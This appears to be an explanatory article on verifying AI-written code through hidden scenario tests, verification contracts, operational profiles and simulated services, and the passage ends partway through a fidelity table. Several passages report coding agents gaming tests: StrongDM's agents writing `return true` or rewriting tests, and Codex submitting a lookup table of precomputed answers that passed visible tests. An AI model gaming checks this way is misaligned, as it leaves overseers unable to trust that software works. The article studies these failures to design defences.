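# Verifying AI-written software without reading all of it: scenario tests, production telemetry and the limits of trust

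## Why evidence has to stand in for reading the code

Software verification means checking whether a program does what it is supposed to do. Programmers do this by running the program to see what happens and by reading each other's code. This reading, called code review, is the customary last step before a change goes live. A second person reads the new lines, asks why a condition is there, and sometimes spots a case the author forgot. Code review works as long as people can read code about as fast as it is written. AI systems now write code much faster than people can read it, so the decision to release software increasingly depends on evidence about how it behaves.

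### From a request to a running program

When a chatbot writes a few lines of code, a person still has to paste them into a file and try them out. A coding agent can do this itself. It is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it open files and run commands. Given a request such as "let customers download their invoices", it plans the steps, edits the relevant files, runs the result and uses any error messages to revise the code, repeating this until the checks available to it pass.

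The change came quickly. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, places the copy-and-paste stage in 2023 to 2025. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People still choose the goal, but sometimes they supply little else. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of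 the Linux operating system.

An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that are checked before anyone merges them into the main code. Many of these checks are tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare its output with the expected output. The line that makes the comparison, called an assertion, states a condition that must be true at that point for the test to pass.

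Continuous integration runs the tests automatically whenever a change arrives. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes this process at Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans in which AI agents built the features and nearly all of the tests. Every pull request triggers a new build of the server software, database, sample data and web pages. Scripted browsers then click through the site as a user would. If every assertion holds, the display turns green.

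After the merge, the code goes into production, the live system with real users and real data. There it emits telemetry: logs that record single events, metrics such as the number of errors per minute, and traces that follow one request through the system's parts. This telemetry adds to the evidence that tests provided before the release.

### More code than people can read

In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) takes this figure from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The growth in the amount of code matters more for anyone who has to review it. According to the same prospectus, the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

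The 45-fold figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution." For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase, counting lines merged into its codebase, so some of the jump from eight to 45 may come from a different way of counting. The company also cautioned that lines of code measure quantity and that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Reviewers, however, have to read the useless lines too. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics firm GitClear showing roughly four times the code for about a tenth more delivered value, and notes that people still have to review all of that code.

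That leaves little time for review. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A colleague who spent eight unbroken hours reviewing those 27 changes would have had less than 18 minutes for each. At ten lines a minute, a brisk pace for unfamiliar code, reading Carlini's compiler once would take about four working weeks. Anthropic reported that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" inside the company. The volume of code is growing outside AI laboratories too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

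Many teams let a machine read the code. According to Osmani, more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involves an agent. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic applied it to past incidents on its claude.ai site and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a real gain, since some very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds. A model's favourable review is still an opinion about the code, and someone has to decide whether to believe it.

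Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that because line-by-line review cannot keep pace with AI-written code, human control has to move from the code to the evidence about it. They ask what evidence would be enough for a person to authorise a release.

### A team that stopped reading

StrongDM, a company that makes software to control who may use which computer systems, had already tried working this way. On 14 July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, founded an AI team with his colleagues Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that they wrote a charter in the first hour of the first day, and that its most important line was "Hands off", meaning that nobody would write code by hand. By February 2026, when he published his account, the team's rules were that people must neither write code nor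 review it.

The ban on reviewing code is much stranger than the ban on writing it by hand, and it may have come later. Willison (2026) gives the team's starting rule only as "no hand-coded software" in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, a programmer's report of a visit to the team in October 2025.

McCarthy thought the experiment might succeed because, he writes, long runs began to accumulate correct work after a revision of Claude in October 2024. With earlier models, mistakes had piled up over a long job until the program collapsed. Even so, the team did not get far until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts, such as writing `return true`.

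Suppose the software must decide whether a user may open a document, and the only test checks that Ana can open a document she owns. A proper solution looks up the document's owner and compares that name with the user's. A function whose entire body is `return true` also passes, but it lets everyone open every document. McCarthy mentions that an agent can rewrite a test to match the code, or rewrite the code so that it passes trivially.

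Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what it stands for. It can happen without any intent to deceive. If the job ends when the tests pass, any program that passes will end it, and Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a small set of tests than meet the specification, the written statement of what the software must do. StrongDM responded by writing realistic user stories, often stored outside the codebase. It ran them against imitations of outside services and estimated how many of the runs would satisfy a user.

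The team's software helped to manage user permissions, where a stray `return true` is about the worst bug possible. Willison remarks that security software is the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the two rules invert how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is unprepared for this. When a colleague approves a change, at least one person besides its author has vouched for it. Under StrongDM's rules nobody vouches for the code itself, so the case for releasing it is only as strong as the tests and other checks behind it. This raises what Willison calls the most consequential question in software development at the moment, which is how anyone can prove that a program works if agents wrote both the program and its tests.

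### Tests that agree with a wrong program

Hiding the tests or forbidding agents to edit them prevents some of the shortcuts, but a harder problem arises even when agents take no shortcuts.

Every test needs an input and some way of deciding whether the output is correct. Software engineers call the deciding part the test oracle. The test oracle problem is that a trustworthy oracle has to come from somewhere, and often there is no obvious place to get one. Take a British shop whose specification says to add value-added tax at the standard rate. That rate is 20 percent. Until January 2011 it was 17.5 percent, and plenty of old code and old web pages still contain the old figure. Suppose an agent writes this:

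```
def vat(price):
    return price * 0.175

def test_vat():
    assert vat(100) == 17.5
```

The first two lines are the program and the last two are its test. The test runs the function on a price of £100, gets £17.50, compares that with the expected £17.50 and passes. The correct answer is £20, but the test misses the error because the program and the test's expected value both came from the same misreading. More tests written with the old rate would also pass. For a price of £200, the function would return £35 and the test would expect £35. Checking that the tests exercise every line of the program would not help either, since they already do.

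This is a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent parts go wrong on the same inputs. People are prone to it too, which is one reason programmers have long been advised not to test their own programs. A test can expose the error only if its expected figure comes from outside the agent's reading of the task, such as from the tax authority's published rate or an invoice that an accountant has worked out by hand. A second agent might supply the figure, but Sion and April note that this helps only if the second agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation, for instance by looking at the first agent's code. Even then, if both agents run on the same model, they may have absorbed the same outdated figure in training.

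Sion and April add a less obvious kind of failure, the only one that occurred in their own experiment. An agent can fully understand the specification, write a correct program and still test only the behaviour it happened to consider. Suppose the shop's software also handles refunds correctly, but no test covers them. If another agent later breaks the refund code, every test will still pass.

### Four gaps between intention and production

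A wrong tax rate is one place where software can part company with what people wanted. Sion and April distinguish four, using a scheme that they adapt from earlier work on requirements. Call what people actually want *R*, the written specification *S*, the program *P*, and the assumptions about the environment in which it will run *W*. The software is right if two things hold:

- *P* satisfies *S*: the program does what the specification demands.
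- *S* and *W* together guarantee *R*: if the program meets its specification and the environment is as assumed, people get what they wanted.

The requirement gap lies between *R* and *S*. The shop wants to charge the tax it legally owes, but its specification requires adding the standard rate to every sale, and children's clothes are zero-rated in Britain. A program that follows the specification exactly will overcharge parents. It will also pass every test derived from the specification, whoever writes them, because the tests all start from the same mistake. Someone who knows the business has to read the specification to catch it. A careful tester can at least raise questions about the specification. In one of Sion and April's examples, users may read only the documents they own, which leaves open whether an administrator may read everything.

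The conformance gap is the difference between *S* and *P*, and the 17.5 percent function is an example of it. Testing is meant to find this gap, and Sion and April think it is the only one of the four that verification against the specification can close. Tests alone may not close it completely, because they try a finite number of inputs, and a program that handles all of them correctly may fail on the next. With sound oracles, more tests narrow the gap, and how narrow it has to be depends on how serious a failure would be.

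What about a program whose whole body is `return 20`? If the only test the builder can see uses a price of £100, it passes. Sion and April call the distance between the visible tests and the specification the evaluation gap, and they give it a measure:

evaluation gap = Pr(*P* passes the visible tests) − Pr(*P* passes the hidden tests)

Pr stands for probability over a set of programming tasks, and the hidden tests come from the same specification as the visible ones but are never shown to the builder. If agents wrote 100 programs, one per task, and 95 passed the visible tests while 70 passed the hidden ones, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Adding visible tests is a poor solution because the builder can fit its program to those too. Sion and April's solution is to keep the verifier's tests away from the builder. Testing can therefore deal with this gap too, provided that the hidden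 tests stay hidden and check only what the specification requires.

The model gap lies between *W* and production. Suppose the tax function now uses the right rate and all its tests supply prices before tax, but the shop's live catalogue stores prices with tax included. An item worth £100 before tax arrives as £120, the function adds another £24, and the customer pays tax on the tax. No test fails, because the tests and the program rest on the same assumption about the catalogue. Sion and April give an example that is harder to foresee. A payment service must never charge twice when a customer's request is repeated, but the test environment does not model repeated requests that reach several copies of the server at once. A more faithful test environment would catch some of these errors, but it would still be built on assumptions about production. Sion and April therefore leave this gap to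 evidence from the running system. When an incident or an odd trace contradicts an assumption, it becomes a new guarantee to check or a new question for the people who approve the specification.

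## Stating what the software must do and writing hidden scenario tests

The earlier rule that a payment service must never charge a customer twice for a repeated request is too vague to be much use to a tester, because it doesn't define a repeated request. If a customer pays £12 for a book twice in one afternoon, her phone may have repeated a request, or she may have bought a second copy. Someone has to decide how the software should distinguish these cases before anyone can write a test for them. Otherwise the coding agent will make that decision in code that nobody is reading.

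### Turning a requirement into guarantees

Sion and April propose writing the answers down in a Verification Contract. The specification describes the software, while the contract states what someone must demonstrate before people accept it. Under each requirement, the contract lists guarantees (claims that an observation could prove false), the evidence each guarantee needs, and any open questions. An agent may draft the contract from the specification, but a person has to approve it before any code exists, so that the builder (the agent that writes the software) cannot weaken the claims to match what it has made.

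Their worked example is the rule that users can read only the documents they own. One of its four guarantees is that no request by user A may return a document that another user, B, owns, whether A opens it directly, lists it, searches for it, pages through results or exports it. The list of routes is the useful part, because a programmer who guards the direct route can easily forget the export button.

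For payments, Sion and April give only the requirement, which is that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. Engineers call this idempotence, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. The usual way to get it is an idempotency key, a unique label that the customer's app attaches to each payment. Suppose the server records a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The app has no confirmation that the payment went through, so it sends the request again with the same key. The server looks up the key, finds the existing payment and returns the original receipt.

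A full contract entry might look like this. The wording is illustrative, but the rule about logging in again and the question about empty keys come from the payment service in Sion and April's study.

```
REQ-23  Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction.

Guarantees
G23.1  Requests from one user with the same key and the same
       details create exactly one transaction.
G23.2  This holds even if the user logs in again between requests.
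G23.3  A retry returns the receipt of the original transaction.
G23.4  Requests with different keys create separate transactions,
       even for the same amount to the same payee.
G23.5  Two users who send the same key each get their own
       transaction.

The evidence comes from three checks. The first runs random sequences of payments, timeouts, retries and logins, and counts the transactions after each sequence (E23.a). In the second, faults are planted in the key-handling code, and the tests must detect every one (E23.b). The third sends the same retry to two copies of the server at once (E23.c).

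Open questions
Is an empty key valid?
What happens if a key comes back with a different amount?
For how long must the server remember a key?
```

Without G23.4, a server that refused every payment would meet the requirement. A rule that begins with "never" usually needs a second rule about what must still happen. G23.2 guards against the less obvious mistake of tying each key to a login session instead of to the user. With that mistake, retries work until a customer's session expires between two attempts, and then she pays twice.

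E23.c needs a test environment with several copies of the server. A team without one cannot produce this evidence and should record that instead of quietly dropping the line. In the sample report that accompanies their contract, Sion and April recommend blocking a payment change because a timeout followed by a retry left two transactions in the database. They list simultaneous retries across server copies separately, as not verified. They would also scale the evidence to the possible harm. For an access rule, they would plant faults in every access check and require the tests to catch them all, while a few worked examples might be enough for a tool that formats text.

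The contract is appealing because its length grows with the number of requirements and risks, so a person can still read it when the program has become too long to read. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet. In Sion and April's experiment, the verifiers (the agents that produced the evidence) worked directly from the specification, and no one wrote or approved a contract. It is not known whether a busy manager who approves five guarantees would notice that a sixth is missing.

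### Requirements that live in reviewers' heads

Many requirements never reach a specification because maintainers enforce them during code review. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, wanted it to leave certain extra fields out of its output under some conditions. The first version worked, but it changed a public format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer objected, and the contributor added an optional setting instead. A test that checks only whether the fields disappear would have passed both versions, and a team that no longer reads code has no reviewer to object to the first.

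In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such objections would apply to repairs written by AI. They built 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects around constraints from real review comments. Each task has a planted bug, a functional test that fails while the bug remains, and a separate test for the constraint. It also includes one sample repair that passes both tests and another that fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, which shows that the tests measure different things. In a task based on the data library pandas, the program must raise an error when a user tries to save an unsupported type of number, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. A message that says only "not supported" would fix the bug but break the constraint, and the user would have to search for the column that caused the error.

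Four models attempted every task once, with the constraint stated in plain language. They produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these, or 34.3 percent, broke the constraint. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fixed the bug in 227 tasks but passed both tests in only 160. On the tasks about idempotence and duplicate processing, more than a quarter of its otherwise working repairs broke the constraint, though this is a small category.

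Writing the constraint down did help. When He and colleagues included it in the instructions, 70.5 percent of GPT-5.5's working repairs complied, compared with 54.6 percent when they left it out. But smaller models fixed fewer bugs when given the constraint. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 71.6 percent of tasks without it and 61.7 percent with it, although some of that difference may be chance, since each model had one attempt per task.

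The 34 percent comes from tasks that offer more chances to break a rule than ordinary work does, because He and colleagues kept only constraints that a test can check and that a natural-looking repair could violate. It therefore does not estimate how often AI-written changes break house rules in general. But a capable model that has read a rule will still break it fairly often, so a team that cares about backward compatibility or error messages should state each such rule as a guarantee and also test it.

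### Tests in the form of stories

Customers use many features in a single sitting, but a separate test for each guarantee checks only one at a time. Scenario tests, which are much older than coding agents, address this. Kaner (2003), in *An Introduction to Scenario Testing*, explains them with a story loosely based on real events. Testers of a desktop-publishing program found a small zone near the top right corner of the page where nobody could paste a picture. The programmers thought the bug too minor to risk a fix. The testers then described a mother who could not lay out her daughters' Girl Scout newsletter because its logo belonged in that spot, but the company still refused to fix it. Finally, they found an advertisement for a rival product, PageMaker, with a graphic in the same place. The marketing manager had often bragged that his program could do anything PageMaker could, and the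 bug was gone a week later.

Kaner's ideal scenario test is a story about someone using the program, including why they are using it. It is credible, and complex enough to involve several features. It is also motivating, meaning that someone with influence would insist on a fix if the program failed. Its result is easy to evaluate, and to show why this matters, Kaner cites Glenford Myers's finding that tests had already exposed 35 percent of the bugs that IBM later found in the field. The testers had seen the incorrect output but thought it was correct.

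Kaner needed motivating stories because programmers kept declining to fix problems. Such stories are still useful with a coding agent, which will try to fix any failure it receives, because a person still has to decide whether a failure is bad enough to stop a release. "The bakery could not pay its staff" is easier to weigh than the number of a failed assertion.

Testers still need simpler tests alongside scenarios. Kaner, in *Pattern*, another guide to the same method, recommends scenarios for finding faults in how two or more features interact. He wants testers to check each feature alone first, because one broken step blocks the rest of the scenario. He also warns about coverage, writing that it is common to hear of scenario-driven testing efforts that ran only 30 percent of the program's lines.

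StrongDM's team borrowed the word "scenario" in 2025 for its end-to-end user stories. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep back to check whether a model can generalize beyond its training data. Kaner's testers wrote their stories to show to the programmers, but StrongDM hid many of its scenarios because its agents had taken shortcuts with ordinary tests.

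The two approaches also differ on reuse. Kaner advised against running the same scenario repeatedly, because a program that has handled a combination of features once will probably handle it the next time. That advice suits a program that changes slowly, but an agent may replace half the code overnight, which makes an earlier pass weak evidence that the new version works. Kaner's alternative, varying the details on each run, is still a good idea. It also means a program cannot pass just because the answers for one set of figures are hard-coded.

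### A payment scenario in full

In *Scenario Testing*, a tutorial for testers, Kaner takes the elements of a scenario from the researcher John Carroll: a setting, actors, goals and a plot. A scenario for the payment service could use them like this.

Leila runs a bakery. On the train home, she has to pay two £480 invoices from her flour supplier, numbers 3107 and 3112. The bakery's account holds £1,100 and £130 in wages goes out at midnight, so a third £480 charge would leave her staff unpaid.

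1. Leila logs in on her phone, opens invoice 3107 and presses "Pay". The app creates a key and sends it with the payment.
2. The payment service records the transaction. The train enters a tunnel and the connection drops before the reply arrives.
3. Leila's session expires. When the signal returns she logs in again, opens invoice 3107 and presses "Try again". The app sends the same payment with the same key.
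4. Leila receives a receipt for invoice 3107.
5. Two minutes later she pays invoice 3112, and the app creates a new key.

The run passes if the following are all true at the end:

- The service's records contain exactly two transactions, one for each invoice.
- The account holds £140.
- The receipt in step 4 carries the number of the transaction from step 2.
- Both invoices show as paid.

The details of this scenario expose specific bugs. A service that ties keys to login sessions would charge Leila again in step 3. Another service might ignore keys and discard any payment that matches a recent one in amount and payee. That service would pass a simple retry test but fail this one, because it would discard the payment for invoice 3112. In a useful variation, the connection drops before the first request reaches the service, so the retry has to create the transaction. The final balance should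 still be £140.

Ordinary code can check all four conditions, which meets Kaner's requirement that a scenario test be easy to evaluate. Whether the message on Leila's screen in the tunnel would have reassured her is a matter of judgement, and StrongDM has a language model judge such questions.

### Ordinary, rare and hostile cases

One scenario takes a page, and a real service could have thousands, so a team must choose which ones to write. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, recommended in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) describing in numbers how people will use a system and dividing the effort accordingly. An operational profile lists everything the system does for its users, with the probability of each operation. If testing has to stop early, the operations that people use most will have had the most testing.

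To build an operational profile, a team lists who or what can start an operation, lists the operations, has experts review that list, finds out how often each operation occurs and divides each rate by the total. The rates can come from the logs of an earlier version or from the sales forecast that justified the product. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives the example of a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases to divide among its operations. Processing fax calls made up 17 percent of the service's use, so that operation received 85 test cases.

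A small calculation by Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, shows the benefit. Operation A accounts for 90 percent of use and operation B for 10 percent. Each has ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to find and fix one fault an hour. Weighting the remaining faults by use gives:

- five hours on each: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5
- nine hours on A, one on B: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8

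Spending ten hours on A would lower the score further, to 1.0, but operation B would be released with all ten of its faults. That may be acceptable if B changes the colour of a button, but not if it retries failed payments. Musa and Williams therefore want testers to run every operation at least once unless it is both rare and unimportant, and Musa adjusts the frequencies for critical operations.

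In the payment service, retries after a timeout might make up 1 percent of requests, so a proportional set of 200 scenarios would include only two. But if the service handled a million requests a month, it would face 10,000 retries, each of which could charge a customer twice. A team should write the proportional set first, then add rare but harmful cases. It should count the results of the two groups separately, because only the proportional set represents what an ordinary customer will encounter.

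Usage logs help even less with hostile cases, since they can't show an attack that nobody has tried yet. Kaner suggests listing "disfavored users", such as an embezzling employee, and asking what they would want from the system. For the payment service, one of them might pay £5 and then send the same key with a £500 order, hoping that the server will find the key, report "already paid" and release the goods. This is the second open question in the contract, which now looks more urgent. Another might guess a stranger's key to get a copy of her receipt. Kaner also works through an attack on a web browser that combines a flood of requests with oversized inputs, because a defence may withstand either one alone but fail under both.

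### Keeping the scenarios hidden

The builder must not be able to read the scenarios. Telling it to stay out of a folder is not enough, because an agent that can run commands can also open files. The scenarios belong in a separate repository that the builder's account cannot read. A separate process should run them, and the builder should not be able to start, configure or stop it. The program under test must not be able to read the scenario files either, because it could look up the expected answers while it runs.

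Sion and April also require the verifier to write its first tests from the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, and to freeze them before it sees any code, so that the code cannot influence what it expects. When a test fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee that the program violated, but not the test itself. Even this feedback reveals more about the hidden tests with each round of repair.

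The builder should see all the requirements. The *SWE-Gate* results suggest that hiding a constraint mainly leads to more violations of it, and it is unfair to fail a builder for not doing something it was never told to do. Sion and April ran into this problem in a pilot with 20 small programming tasks. The builder's programs passed the hidden tests in 19 of them. In the other, the hidden tests required a particular result for a negative input, but the specification did not define one. If a hidden scenario checks for behaviour that the specification leaves open, someone has to settle the point in the specification before the failure counts against the program.

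### What hidden tests find in larger programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used 30 programming tasks to try to measure how much visible tests miss. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. Another 93 tests, on average, remain hidden.

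Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test may use one query to join employees to departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. The specification states that the program will face such combined use, so the hidden tests are meant to add no new requirements. For every task, a reference program passes both sets. For each program the agents wrote, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed, which gives a gap much like Sion and April's evaluation gap.

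Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, or about 8 points for every doubling.

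The trend is loose, with an R² (the share of the variation that the fitted line explains) of only 0.21, so a team could not predict its gap from the size of its program. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible interactions between features, which rises much faster than the number of features. That would also fit the results of Sion and April, who found no gap on three small services that had precise specifications and were built by a newer model.

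Stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge and a rough guide to programming ability. Weak and strong models scored almost the same on the visible tests, and the difference appeared only on the hidden ones. A team that switches to a cheaper model could therefore get the same visible test results and ship a much worse program. Even the best models had a gap. Anthropic's Claude Code, running a model from early 2026, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three of the study's search strategies.

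Giving the agents more time to revise did not reliably help. The typical gap never reached zero, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An agent can keep adding small fixes that each satisfy one more visible test without building the shared structure needed when features are used together. The problem was clearer in an earlier experiment by the same team on code for graphics processors, where the share of optimisations that improved the visible measure but not real performance rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

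### Cheating or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests. Their case studies don't quite support this interpretation.

In a blatant case of reward hacking, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. That program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it in favor of the lookup program because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

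Such exploits were rare. A more typical program handled each database feature in a separate piece of code. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had produced. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking. A hurried human programmer who tested each feature separately could easily write the same code.

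The hidden tests are also harder than the visible ones, so a low score on them may mean that the agent aimed only at the tests it could see, or that it could not do the harder task at all. In an experiment that helps separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents extra visible tests that combined features, in some runs about as difficult as the hidden ones. If the agents had merely lacked a reason to make the features work together, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task. But it grew by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed in several others, which suggests that the agents had reached the limit of their ability there.

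Carlini's compiler is the clearest evidence that a gap between visible and hidden test scores need not come from gaming the tests. Its agents never saw SpecBench's tests, so they cannot have exploited them, yet the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The compiler had been developed against a collection of valid programs, which never tested whether it rejected invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues present this as a lesson about careful human supervision, but Carlini describes agents working largely unattended. The more practical lesson is to write scenarios in which the software should refuse.

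Whether the agent cheated or lacked the ability makes no difference to the customer whose query fails, but it matters a great deal to the team. Hiding the tests better will not help an agent that cannot do the work, and a stronger model may still take a shortcut if the tests allow one. A small gap between visible and hidden test results is not reassuring by itself. Some of the agents' C compilers had a gap of zero because they did not work at all and failed both sets of tests.

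## Building the test environment: simulated services and injected faults

In Leila's payment scenario, the payment service sends payments to a bank, and the connection drops just after the service records a transaction. To run the scenario a thousand times with different details each time, a team needs a bank that allows this kind of testing and a way to cut the connection at the right moment.

### Where a scenario can run

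Testing against the live service is the most realistic option, but the service limits how many requests a customer may send and may lock out an account that behaves like an attacker's. A test can also damage real data. Cost may be a smaller problem. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues ran 189 tests from Orleans, a Microsoft project, against Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each pass made more than 120,000 calls, and 500 passes cost $74.50.

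Many vendors offer test accounts with play money or empty workspaces. These remove the risk to real customers, but the vendor still sets the limits and decides which failures a tester can trigger.

A team can also record real traffic and play back the responses. This is fast and nearly free, but the recording contains no response to a new kind of request. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a demonstration web shop whose payment service declines charges above $100. The recordings contained no declined payment, so the replayed service approved a charge of $100.01. Over 110 scenarios, weighted towards errors and edge cases, replay produced the right values in at most 1 percent. Replay was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the recordings for two of the three systems contained no response bodies, but a more sophisticated method that had real response bodies still reached only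 7 percent.

The remaining choice is a simulated service, a working imitation that keeps its own records and computes each response. If a test creates a user, the imitation can find that user later. Programmers have long tested against imitations of cloud platforms, called emulators, but imitating a whole business product just for testing used to cost too much. McCarthy writes that engineers who wanted such an imitation did not propose it to their managers, because they knew the answer would be no.

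### StrongDM's imitations of Okta, Slack and Jira

StrongDM's software managed permissions across other companies' products, so the team had its agents build imitations of six of them: Okta (employee logins), Jira (project tracking), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a product's API, the set of requests that other programs can send to it. The agent then wrote the imitation as a single self-contained program, and could add a simplified user interface.

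Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, also used the most popular public client libraries as targets, aiming for complete compatibility. A client library is ready-made code that customers' programs use to call a service. A library written for the real Okta relies on particular fields and formats, so it often fails when an imitation sends something else. The libraries therefore gave the agents a check that did not depend on their reading of the documentation. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compared each imitation with the live service until it found no more differences, though the company does not say how many it found.

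With the imitations, the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying for calls or setting off abuse detection. Willison saw an imitation Slack full of invented employees who had simulated Okta identities and would soon need access to other systems. The team could also test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real products. For example, a tester could switch off the imitation Okta while a manager was revoking someone's access.

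Simulated services also keep the agents away from real accounts. Quarkus, a Java software project, describes a company that gives each of its parallel agents a separate copy of Floci, an emulator of Amazon's cloud. The agents hold no real credentials, and their data disappears when the session ends.

### When the imitation repeats the builder's mistake

Suppose a bank's documentation lists a field called "amount" without giving the unit. The builder sends 480 to pay a £480 invoice. Another agent reads the same page, also assumes pounds, and writes an imitation of the bank's service that records a £480 payment. Every scenario passes, but the live bank counts in pence and pays the flour supplier £4.80. This is the same common-mode failure as the outdated tax rate, except that the mistake is now in the test environment. Hiding the scenarios from the builder does not help, because the scenarios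 still run against the faulty imitation.

Real documentation leaves plenty of room for such mistakes. Mazhar and colleagues found that the formal specification of Azure's file-storage service restricted the values of only 63 of its 107 parameters. They also sent identical calls to five real cloud services and two widely used emulators of those services. The behaviour differed in 94 of 255 API operations (37 percent), although one of the emulators was Microsoft's own. In one case, Microsoft's emulator accepted an upload request that the real service rejected, so faulty code would have passed its tests. In another, the emulator of Amazon's services rejected a valid request. Half of the ten software projects they examined had tests that gave different results on the emulator and the real cloud. In one project, 78 percent of the tests were affected.

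Agents working only from documentation can do worse. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an emulator directly from Amazon's documentation. The emulator matched the real cloud in 3 of 12 sequences of calls. For example, it reported success when a test tried to start a machine that was already running, while the real cloud returns an error. The match rate rose to 11 of 12 when the model first had to describe each resource as a state machine, listing its possible states, the calls that change them and the conditions for each change.

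Twelve sequences are few, and newer models would probably do better, but even a better model cannot look up a fact that the documents leave out. Zhang's experiments with MIRAGE support this. In MIRAGE, a language model stands in for the missing service and answers each request as it arrives. It produced the right values in 93 percent of scenarios when it had the service's source code, and in 18 percent when it had only the calling program's code and a summary of past traffic. Two stronger models together fixed just 11 of the 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without the source code. Giving the original model one example response for each type of request helped much more. It raised the share of scenarios with correctly structured responses from 33 to 77 percent, and the share that also had the right values from 18 to 40 percent.

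StrongDM did not have Okta's source code, so comparing its imitation with the live service was probably the most important step in its method. The gap between 77 and 40 percent also suggests that client libraries have limits as targets. A library will usually fail if a field is missing, but it will pass along an approval that should have been a refusal.

### Counting the disagreements

A team can measure fidelity by sending the same calls to the imitation and the real service. The following procedure combines the methods of Zhang and of Mazhar and colleagues with a rule for repairs:

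1. Sample calls from production logs, remove personal data, and add rare cases such as refusals and retries by hand.
2. Put the imitation and a vendor's test account in the same starting state.
3. Send both the same sequence of calls. If a later call needs an identifier from an earlier response, use the one that each side returned.
4. Compare the status codes, the structure of the responses and the values, ignoring timestamps and other details that ought to differ. Check the stored data too, because a service can send the right response and save the wrong thing.
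5. Correct the imitation wherever it disagrees, keep the call as a permanent test, and measure again with a fresh sample.

Suppose a team replays 1,000 calls to a payment provider and gets these results:

| Kind of call | Calls replayed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary payments | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Refused payments | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Retries after a timeout | 40 | 14 | 35% |
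| All calls | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |

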